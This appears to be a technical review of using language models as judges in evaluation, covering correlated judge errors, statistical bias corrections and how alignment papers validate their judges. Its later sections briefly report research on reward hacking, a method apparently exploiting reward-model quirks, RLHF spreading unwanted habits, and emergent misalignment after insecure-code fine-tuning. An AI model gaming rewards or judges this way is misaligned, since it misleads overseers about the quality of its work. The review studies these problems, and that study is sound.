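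A majority vote does not always beat the best member of the panel. In the Arena experiment, the five judges' majority put four pairs of models in the wrong order, while Haiku and Flash-Lite each got only two wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar result with nine models from seven companies. On three sets of questions about what follows from a short text, the panel was right 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2% of the time. On a set of paired answers with known winners, which is closer to AlpacaEval, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best judge 95.5%.

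Despite these results, panels are still useful to a group with no labelled examples. Such a group can't find out which judge is best, and a panel protects it from relying on a judge like Luna.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli's questions about short texts came with labels from 100 people each, so one person's odd choice could hardly affect the results. This makes them better evidence of shared errors than single Arena votes, although the majority label isn't always clearly right when people are split. Kohli measured how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey sampling:

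n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If φ is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and if it is 1, they are worth one. On the first set of questions φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

For the two judges who are each right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.39 means that both are wrong on 10% of comparisons, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent. When they agree, they are right 87% of the time, rather than 94%. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

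Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged about 0.39, compared with 0.44 for two models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated errors, at 0.60, followed by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.59. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same pattern among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had developed them. Replacing GPT-4 with a stronger judge may therefore produce better judgments, but not necessarily more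 independent ones.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models, using the judge's own answers as the key. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too, and underrated stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes rejected.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used Kohli's three sets of questions and found that even 32 judges were worth only about two votes by his measure. When they replaced one or two of the most accurate judges in panels of five or seven with weaker ones that made different mistakes, the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, but finding suitable replacements again required human labels.

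### Agreement with other judges and agreement with people

Two recent studies of legal writing seem to disagree. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for new judges. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers out of ten using the official marking schemes. Their four rankings of the models were almost identical. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are the same, was 0.984, and even the two least similar rankings ordered only 13 of the 253 pairs of models differently.

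Several features of the test made agreement likely. The marking schemes listed the expected points and their value, which left less to the judges' discretion. The models' average scores ranged from 1.8 to 7.0, so most pairs of models were easy to rank. The judges also passed a check on their use of the marking schemes, giving an average of 9.96 to answers that a model had written with access to the scheme. But no person graded any of the answers, and Pires and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is not the same as correctness. All four judges might reward formal language or miss the same legal errors.

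Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with human ones in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three different prompts. Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then rated how thorough each step of the analysis was. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. The three models' ratings had correlations of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges are consistent with a pattern that models share, and not with human judgment.

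Their figures support that conclusion less strongly than it first appears. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, so the students' agreement was low even though they were within one point of each other 87% of the time. No judge could correlate strongly with such ratings. It helps to work out what to expect if judges and people respond to the same quality and differ only by independent errors. The correlation between a judge and a person should then be

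r(judge, person) = √( r(judge, judge) × r(person, person) ).

If we treat the agreement figures as correlations and allow for an average of three students being steadier than one, we get about 0.31 for the law study. One judge was above that and two were below, so any shared bias may be modest. The students and the models also ranked the three prompts in the same order, so the law study and *Magis-Bench* are not far apart on rankings.

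*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of shared bias. Five judges, including GPT-4, rated answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, and three people also rated each answer. The table compares the observed average correlations with those the formula predicts.

| Criterion | Between judges | Between people | Predicted, judge and person | Found, judge and person |
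|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural use of language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the model judges agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The judges must therefore have shared something that people did not respond to. The gap was smaller for the task's requirements, which a rater can check. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that models have the same blind spots because their training data overlaps and their preference training is similar. Combining the judges' scores moved the result closer to what the judges shared, not to the human ratings.

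Judges can also agree with each other and with people. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three judges agreed at 0.82, and their average score correlated with the average of three human raters at 0.77 to 0.80, including for languages with little training data. But judges can agree with each other whether or not they also agree with people. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a study in which models predicted the results of A/B tests, therefore recommends comparing judges' agreement with each other to their agreement with known results before treating a consensus as evidence.

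How well a judge agrees with people also depends on which people are chosen. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers. A judge that disagrees with Arena's voters might still agree with specialists.

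### How much the choice of judge matters

Judges differ in their underlying model, instructions and rating scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff separated these effects in October 2026 by combining ten models with three prompts and four scales. The resulting 120 judges rated how positive or how toxic several hundred sentences were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of 10 to 15 people per sentence.

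Most of the judges gave scores close to the human averages. The choice of model most affected whether a judge scored too high or too low. Changing the model reversed the direction of the error in 83% of comparisons, while changing the prompt or the scale did so in 38% to 53%. For toxicity, the scale affected the average size of the error more than the model did, mainly because judges gave inflated ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

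In a second task, judges with different models, prompts and amounts of reasoning decided whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, but this figure is partly circular because the researchers took the majority's verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the judges agreed, which happened on all but 47 questions. The researchers resolved those 47 by hand. On these questions, changing the model changed 36.5% of verdicts, changing the prompt changed 17.5%, and changing the amount of reasoning changed 13.5%.

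Judges with similar accuracy could also make opposite mistakes. On questions where nearly all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by accepting wrong ones.

The models' errors often went in opposite directions, so averaging three models' ratings reduced the average deviation from the human ratings by 35% to 37%. Averaging three independent errors centred on zero would have reduced it by about 42%, so this was close to the best that averaging could do. Panels therefore seem good at correcting one model's tendency to score high or low, but less good at correcting mistakes that all models make on the same questions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff didn't test comparisons between two answers, so their percentages may not apply to AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard.

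### Interpreting a cross-check

When a second judge reverses a result, the result depends on the choice of judge. In the preference-leakage experiments, GPT-4o and Gemini each preferred the Mistral model trained on that judge's own answers. A paper that reported only GPT-4o's verdicts would therefore have presented a preference for familiar text as evidence of a better model. But a reversal doesn't show which judge is wrong. The original result may be sound if the second judge is as far from human preferences as Luna was.

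When the second judge confirms a result, an explanation that applies only to GPT-4, such as a preference for its own wording, becomes less likely. The confirmation is stronger evidence if the second judge has no connection to the baseline or to the candidate's training data. It does little to rule out preferences that the judges share. In Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Markdown far more than GPT-4o did, so a method that only taught a model to use headings and bold text could show an even larger gain with either of them as the second judge.

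Two judges may also agree that a method helps but disagree about how much. If the gain is eight points under GPT-4 and two under another judge, the cross-check supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Adding a third or fourth judge would not show which figure is closer to what people would say. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* recommends using a small set of human labels from the task itself to find out.

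## Correcting a judge with a small set of human labels

With a small set of human labels, researchers can estimate the error in a judge's win rate and subtract it. AlpacaEval's length regression uses no human labels, but it adjusts for only one known feature. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that when a judge often picks the longer answer, its verdicts alone can't show whether longer answers are better or the judge is biased toward length. Separating the two requires an assumption, which a few trusted labels can test. Among fifteen judges, cheap ones strongly favoured wordy answers and the most capable ones did not, so the assumption needs testing for each judge.

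### Why high agreement does not limit the error

Suppose that a judge compares a candidate with a baseline, and leave ties aside. Let h be the candidate's win rate with people. Let s be the chance that the judge picks the candidate when people do, and t the chance that it picks the baseline when people do. The judge reports a win either when it recognises a real one or when it mistakes a loss for a win, so its win rate is

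p = s·h + (1 − t)(1 − h).

Solving for h gives the human win rate:

h = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

If s = 0.85, t = 0.65 and p = 0.60, then h = 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50. The judge agrees with people on 75% of prompts, but its win rate is ten points too high because it turns 17.5% of all comparisons into false wins and 7.5% into false losses. The agreement rate doesn't reveal this bias because it depends only on the sum of the two error rates, not on the difference between them.

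*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out the worst case. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of comparisons, its score for a model can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. The scores of two models can be off in opposite directions, so agreement guarantees the right order only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At the 85% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found on MT-Bench, the difference must be more than 30 points. To guarantee the order of two models that are two points apart, agreement would have to be above 99%. Real judges may do far better if their errors fall evenly on all models, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors are even.

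Dorner and colleagues illustrated the effect of uneven errors by using GPT-4's answers to MMLU, 84% of them correct, as the answer key. They simulated a series of increasingly accurate models by correcting some of the mistakes in Claude Sonnet's answers. GPT-4's key ranked these models badly out of order. Wherever Claude and GPT-4 had made the same mistake, the corrected model lost a point. They also proved that on questions with two possible answers, if every candidate is right wherever the judge is right, the judge's key ranks the candidates in exactly the reverse of their true order.

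### Borrowed error rates

Rogan and Gladen published the formula for h in 1978 to correct disease rates measured with imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. People label a sample of comparisons, and s is the share of the candidate's wins in those labels that the judge also counts as wins. The same share for the baseline's wins is t.

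Lee and colleagues show that s and t can be estimated once from these labels and reused for later candidates, even much better or worse ones, provided that s and t stay the same. They change if training alters the features that sway the judge. Suppose that a method trains the model from the example to use more lists, which sway the judge but not people. People still prefer the model half the time, but s rises to 0.90 and t falls to 0.60. The judge's win rate is now 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 65%. With the old values of s and t, the "corrected" win rate is (0.65 + 0.65 − 1) / 0.50 = 60%, which looks like a ten-point gain from training. The uncorrected win rate rose by only five points, and dividing by s + t − 1 doubled the error. With a poor judge, for which s + t − 1 is 0.2, the same five points would become 25.

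Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers, so the estimates could be compared with the true difference in accuracy. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

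| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, same s and t for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, each model's own s and t | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, Gemma was actually ahead of Qwen, but using the same s and t for both models made it appear far behind, and the result looked certain. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (s + t − 1 was 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). Using separate values for each model removed the false certainty, but dividing by a number as small as 0.09 made the interval too wide to be useful.

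Fiedler recommends reporting s + t − 1 for each model and treating a clear difference between models as a warning. The shared correction can be wrong even without such a difference. In mathematics, the difference was within sampling error, but the shared correction still made the result worse. In the example with lists, s + t − 1 is 0.5 both before and after training, so the check would give no warning.

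Values of s and t taken from an older benchmark can also be too high for comparing two versions of one model. GPT-4 agrees with people far more often when one answer is clearly better, so a benchmark with many such pairs inflates both values, and the formula then corrects too little.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a different correction, meant for any field with many cheap predictions and few reliable measurements. It does not need s and t. The judge gives a verdict on every prompt, and people label a random sample of n of them, leaving N without human labels. The estimate of the human win rate is

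(judge's average on the N unlabelled prompts) + (average of human minus judge on the n labelled prompts).

The second term estimates the judge's bias for this particular candidate, whatever its cause. The verdicts don't have to be 0 or 1, so the method also works with ties and with AlpacaEval 2's fractional scores. The variance of the estimate is

Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n,

and its square root is the standard error.

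Suppose people label 200 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts for the candidate in the first example. On the other 605, the judge's win rate is 60%. On the labelled prompts, the judge gives the candidate 35 wins that people gave to the baseline, and gives the baseline 15 that people gave to the candidate. The human win rate minus the judge's on these prompts is (15 − 35) / 200 = −0.10, so the corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The judge's verdicts and the human–judge differences both have a variance of 0.24, so the standard error is √(0.24 / 605 + 0.24 / 200) = 0.040, or 4.0 percentage points.

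The bias is gone, but averaging the 200 human labels and ignoring the judge would have given a standard error of 3.5 points. The judge is wrong so often that correcting it adds more noise than its extra verdicts remove. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this weakness by taking a weighted average of the two estimates, with weight λ on the corrected judge and 1 − λ on the human average. The best weight is

λ = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(judge)).

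If the judge's verdicts are uncorrelated with people's, λ is 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels. In the example, λ is 0.39.

| Estimate of the win rate | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 805 prompts | +10 points | 1.7 points |
| 200 human labels alone | none | 3.5 points |
| Formula with s and t from the 200 labels | close to none | 7.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | none | 4.0 points |
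| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | none | 3.2 points |

Using the judge's verdicts alone gives the smallest standard error but also the only badly wrong estimate. The formula does worst of the corrected estimates because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors and then magnifies the remaining uncertainty. When two models are evenly matched, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time on both kinds of comparison for the formula to beat a simple count of the human labels, even with unlimited verdicts. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Arena votes and found none accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval. In their main test, the formula reduced the bias for all six models, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

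The weighted method also did better in Fiedler's tests. It estimated Gemma's lead in mathematics at −0.9 points, close to the true +0.3. In biology its estimate was +14.9, which has the right sign but is three times the true value, and the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 just misses that value. Correction can't fully make up for a judge that is barely better than chance on one of the models.

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled prompts are a random sample of the test prompts and that the same candidate model answered them all. If researchers label only prompts that look easy to judge, or reuse labels of answers the model gave before training, the correction measures the wrong bias. A comparison of two training methods therefore needs human labels for both models' answers. The labels must also come from the people whose opinion the evaluation is meant to measure.

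### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much a judge can add to a set of human labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's on one candidate, no unbiased method can give a more precise estimate than 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many human labels would give alone, however many verdicts the judge supplies. The weighted estimate reaches the best precision possible. In the running example ρ² is 0.26, so 200 labels with a judge are at most as precise as about 270 without one. To show that a five-point lead over the baseline exceeds two standard errors, researchers would need 400 human labels without a judge and about 300 with one. At the $300 per 1,000 comparisons that AlpacaEval's developers paid, the judge saves about $30.

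Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives good answers. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so using it reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

If 90% of a candidate's answers are good, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts give no information about which answers are bad. A real judge that is right 88% of the time makes more mistakes than that, so its verdicts can't give much information either. The factor of two is also a best case, which requires a nearly perfect candidate and a judge that catches every bad answer while wrongly rejecting about as many good ones. If the candidate is instead right wherever the judge is, and on some other questions too, the factor is at most 1.125 on two-answer questions, which saves one label in nine.

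The proof assumes yes-or-no scores, labelled prompts drawn at random, and a method that doesn't model which prompts the judge gets wrong. For scores between 0 and 1, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference. Sampling separately from each subject could help if the judge is strong in some of them. But the limit was above two in only six of MMLU's 57 subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in none when GPT-4 judged Claude.

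When the theorem is applied to win rates, the candidate's "accuracy" is its human win rate against the baseline. In an even contest that is 50%, and a judge with 75% agreement is above it, so the factor of two doesn't apply, but the limit from ρ still does. If the judge's errors are balanced, each human label in an even contest is worth at most 1.19 labels at 70% agreement and 1.96 at 85%. Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench's six models and found values close to two for some models but none above two.

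The theorem does apply when an old judge grades much stronger models. Suppose people prefer a new model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's stored answers on 90% of prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo as judge agrees with them on 80%. Correction can then save at most half of the human labels, and it saves about 17% if the judge's error rate is the same whichever answer people prefer. In that case, a group that needs the precision of 1,000 human labels would still have to collect about 830, however many verdicts it got from the judge.

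A judge can save more human labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised evaluator. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model being evaluated, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

### Arena's AutoEval scores

Arena's AutoEval scores, which it describes as "immediate, calibrated model ratings", come from a reward model trained on millions of human votes. Arena reports that this model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5.

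To rate a new model, Arena samples prompts and answers from live comparisons and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers, and Arena converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the new model wins. Arena then combines these artificial votes with the human votes on other models and calculates a rating in the usual way. The process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted on the new model.

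To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and rated models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. If these are points on Arena's rating scale, this is a demanding test, because a 10-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of only 51.4%. Within 5 points, even human votes could not separate the models.

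This is calibration to human votes in general, and Arena describes no step that estimates the reward model's bias for each new candidate. Until people vote on a new model, its score depends on the errors learned from earlier models carrying over to it. The same is true of borrowed values of s and t. The test suggests that the errors mostly did carry over for models released in the months after April. It is weaker evidence for a model with an unusual style, or for one that its developers optimised for a similar reward model. Arena notes that users' preferences drift and that differences between models become subtler, so the reward model needs fresh votes to stay accurate.

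## What remains of published gains

The paper that introduced DPO included a small human study, so readers can compare the gain as judged by GPT-4 with the gain as judged by people. Most later claims have to be checked in other ways, such as with tests that have known answers.

### DPO and its human study

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one. DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons, and PPO's won 57% at best. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO won 26%.

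To check GPT-4's judgments, the researchers also had volunteers compare three sets of summaries with PPO's best ones. They tried two GPT-4 prompts. In one, they asked only which summary better covered the important points, and in the other, they also asked which was more concise. The table shows how often each set beat PPO's best summaries.

| Summaries from | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
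|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| The starting model | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO with more random word choice | 13% | 12% | 17% |

With the simple prompt, PPO would have come out slightly ahead of DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because, with the simple one, GPT-4 favoured long, repetitive summaries more than people did. This choice helped their method, but the human votes support it. If the 272 responses in the first row were independent, 58% is more than two standard errors above an even split.

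GPT-4 agreed with people on individual DPO comparisons slightly more often with the simple prompt (70%) than with the concise one (67%), although the simple prompt's win rate was further from the human win rate. Choosing the prompt by agreement alone would have reversed the paper's conclusion about DPO and PPO.

The table also gives an estimate of DPO's improvement over the starting model. Converted to Elo, DPO is 56 points above PPO in the human votes and the starting model is 49 points below PPO. DPO's gain is therefore 105 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 65% against the starting model. Under GPT-4's verdicts, the gain is 152 points with the simple prompt and 159 with the concise one, or a win rate of about 71%. The gain in the human votes is roughly two thirds of the gain under GPT-4, though noise in the human votes may account for part of the difference.

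In one of the paper's experiments, models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a classifier rather than GPT-4 scored the results. For any given amount of drift from the starting model, DPO got the highest scores, even compared with a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores. This is good evidence that DPO optimizes its objective efficiently, but we can infer little about honesty or safety from the tone of film reviews.

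*β-DPO* (2024), a later paper on a variant of DPO, still used a prompt close to the simple one, which had matched people's judgments less well. It had GPT-4 choose the summary that better covers the most important points, with no mention of concision.

### Tests with known answers

Many papers on DPO's successors relied mainly on judge benchmarks. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) cites several that reported mostly or only such scores, among them the paper that introduced SimPO (2024), a simpler variant of DPO that does not need a reference model during training. The abstracts of these papers claimed broader benefits, including better reasoning, better instruction following and less harm.

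Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to test whether such benefits come with higher judge scores. It combines 19 existing tests with known answers, a total of 152,380 items. The tests cover world knowledge, instruction following and safety, which stand in for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. They count one model as better aligned than another only if it does better on all three.

They first compared how existing leaderboards scored eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, correlated at 0.94 with each other, and Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Arena. Arena-Hard's correlations with LiveBench and HELM were only 0.51 and 0.40, while those for Arena's human votes were somewhat higher, at 0.65 and 0.68. But with eight models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the abstract's claim that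 judge preferences do not correlate with concrete measures is stronger than these figures can support.

The training experiment is more informative. Feuer and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on three instruction datasets, each with and without further DPO training on UltraFeedback.

| Training | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
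| Tulu, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard score in all three cases but lowered the knowledge score by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Changes in instruction following were within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety improved each time, by 5.0 points for Magpie and by less than one point for the other two. DPO therefore improved more than the judge's scores, but the other gains were usually small.

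The size of the gain the judge measured was also a poor guide to the size of the safety gain. DPO raised the Arena-Hard Elo of the Tulu and Magpie models by about 199 points each, but safety rose by 0.4 points for one model and 5.0 for the other.

The conflict between Arena-Hard and SOS-Bench is even clearer when comparing datasets. Before DPO, the Magpie model scored about four times as high as the Tulu model on Arena-Hard, but the Tulu model did better on every SOS-Bench measure (knowledge, instruction following and safety). The same was true after DPO. A developer choosing between them by GPT-4 win rate would have picked the model that SOS-Bench rates as less aligned.

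UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so preference leakage may explain part of DPO's gain on Arena-Hard. Feuer and colleagues also tested only 8-billion-parameter models in this experiment. Some of the other methods they tried, most notably ORPO, did better than DPO, but none improved on the starting model in every respect.

A defender of DPO could reply that a model can explain a topic more clearly without knowing more facts, and that these tests do not measure clarity. Knowledge is also a poor measure of honesty, since a well-informed model can still mislead people. People might have seen an improvement in the DPO models' answers, but nobody asked them. Even so, the results show that a large gain in win rate is poor evidence for specific claims about knowledge, instruction following or safety.

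### What the judge rewarded

Feuer and colleagues changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge compared answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Across the tested models, and averaged over four judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the score for style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

The near-perfect correlation for style does not prove that style determined the verdicts. Correctness also had a high correlation, and because the judge produced all its judgments in one reply, a favorable overall judgment could have raised its style rating. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are not independent.

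Changing the answers themselves is a better test. The researchers took the answers of the Magpie model with DPO, applied one kind of change at a time to all of them, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Introducing an error into one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Repetitive wording lowered it by 8%, compression by 63%, and a sarcastic tone by 96%. These drops are not fully comparable, because a sarcastic rewrite changes a whole answer while a factual error may change a single word. Still, a judge that lowers the score by only 13% when every answer contains a serious error cannot be relied on to detect when training makes a model less accurate.

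Feuer and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask for general tests with known answers whenever a paper makes broad claims about alignment. They analyzed judges only on Arena-Hard and warn against assuming that every judge benchmark has the same biases.

### How papers from 2026 check their judge

Papers on alignment methods still use GPT models as judges, but they differ in how much they do to justify this.

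*VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains separate models for different values, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, on preference pairs in which the values mostly agree, and then averages the models' parameters. Reward models score the results, and GPT-4, as an "independent third-party judge", compares the answers with those of other methods. The main text cites earlier papers to support using GPT-4 as a judge, but reports no human check of its own.

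GPT-4 did not supply the reward scores, so its win rates are a partly independent check. The two measures disagreed about one rival method, which had competitive reward scores but low win rates. The paper suggests that this method may have exploited quirks of the reward models. That is plausible, but GPT-4's preferences could also explain the disagreement, and only human ratings could distinguish the two explanations. Each test set has 200 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

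Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use GPT-4 to rule out reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards with poor answers. Their method uses a reward model to steer a language model's choice of words as it writes. The same reward model scores the finished answers, so a high score could result from hacking. GPT-4 therefore graded answers from the new method and three alternatives on a scale of 1 to 10, using 300 randomly chosen prompts. On average, the new method's answers scored at least as high as the alternatives' answers in 66.8%, 69.6% and 66.7% of comparisons. The researchers take this as evidence that hacking does not account for the gains.

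These figures count every tie as a success, unlike ordinary win rates. If t is the share of ties, two equally good methods would each score (1 + t) / 2, which is 66.7% when a third of comparisons are ties. If only a tenth are ties, a score of 66.8% corresponds to an ordinary win rate of 61.8%, a clear advantage. Ties could be common when a judge gives whole-number grades out of ten, so readers need to know t to interpret the result.

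GPT-4 can probably detect reward hacking that produces incoherent text. It is less likely to detect reward hacking that produces features GPT-4 also favors, such as heavy formatting. Wang and colleagues also scored the answers with a reward model that had not guided the writing, which is a useful check but has the same weakness.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) check their judge more directly in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. They train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a preference model that allows circular preferences, and use GPT-4o-mini as the judge on AlpacaEval 2, where the length-controlled win rate rose from 33.1% to 41.9%. One person judged 500 pairs of answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 442 of them, a kappa of 0.77.

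The counts behind that kappa are more useful than the kappa because they show how far the errors cancel out. GPT-4o-mini recorded 32 wins that the person considered losses and 26 losses that the person considered wins. Its win rate on these pairs was 55.8%, compared with the person's 54.6%. This bias of about one point is small compared with a gain of nearly nine, but it is about as large as the differences between the competing methods, and the pooled counts do not show whether it was the same for each method.

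Huang and colleagues also had two other OpenAI models judge the three methods.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard preference model | 40.6% | 35.3% | 43.1% |
| Circular preference model | 41.1% | 35.8% | 44.9% |
| New method | 41.9% | 36.1% | 46.1% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Huang and colleagues appropriately claim only that the result is robust to the choice of GPT-based judge. The new method's lead over the standard one ranges from 0.9 to 3.1 points, while an ordinary win rate near 40% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.7 points. The judges also share a developer. If they graded the same stored answers, chance variation in those answers would have favored the same method each time.

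*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) has the most thorough checks of the four papers. It studies whether RLHF can spread an unwanted habit if a model's better answers happen to contain it. In the main experiment, the habit is mentioning "AI". GPT-4.1 ranks the answers used for training and later calculates win rates.

Hahm and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 simply favors answers that mention AI. When it compared answers that differed mainly in whether they mentioned AI, it chose the one that didn't 79.4% of the time. They also repeated the labelling with people. In 36.1% of the human-labelled pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 1.3% only the rejected one did. The figures for GPT-4.1's labels were 41.2% and 0.1%.

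As a check across companies, they compared GPT-4.1's judgments with those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The two models had a kappa of 0.77 on pairs of answers but a Kendall correlation of only 0.48 on rankings, which means that their rankings put about a quarter of all possible pairs in opposite orders. This agreement alone would be modest support, but testing the specific bias that could have produced the result gives stronger evidence. The main outcome also doesn't depend on a judge's taste, since the researchers could measure the habit by counting the answers that contained the word.

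### When a judge scores misalignment

Judges also grade harmful behaviour directly. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, behaves badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on either secure or insecure code and had each model complete 240 sentences three times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned.

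The effect appeared in GPT-4o but was consistent in only two of the open models. Training on insecure code lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's average score by 3.1 and 4.4 points in two runs, and Qwen3-235B's by 1.0 and 1.2 points.

To check whether the results depended on the judge, Schreiber and Goldstein had GPT-4.1-mini rescore 100 of the completions that Claude had scored. The two judges' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 and differed by 2.3 points on average. GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of the completions a score of exactly 0 or 10, while Claude gave 39% such a score. In studies that report the share of answers below a cut-off, a judge that favours extreme scores can change that share even if it ranks the answers similarly to another judge.

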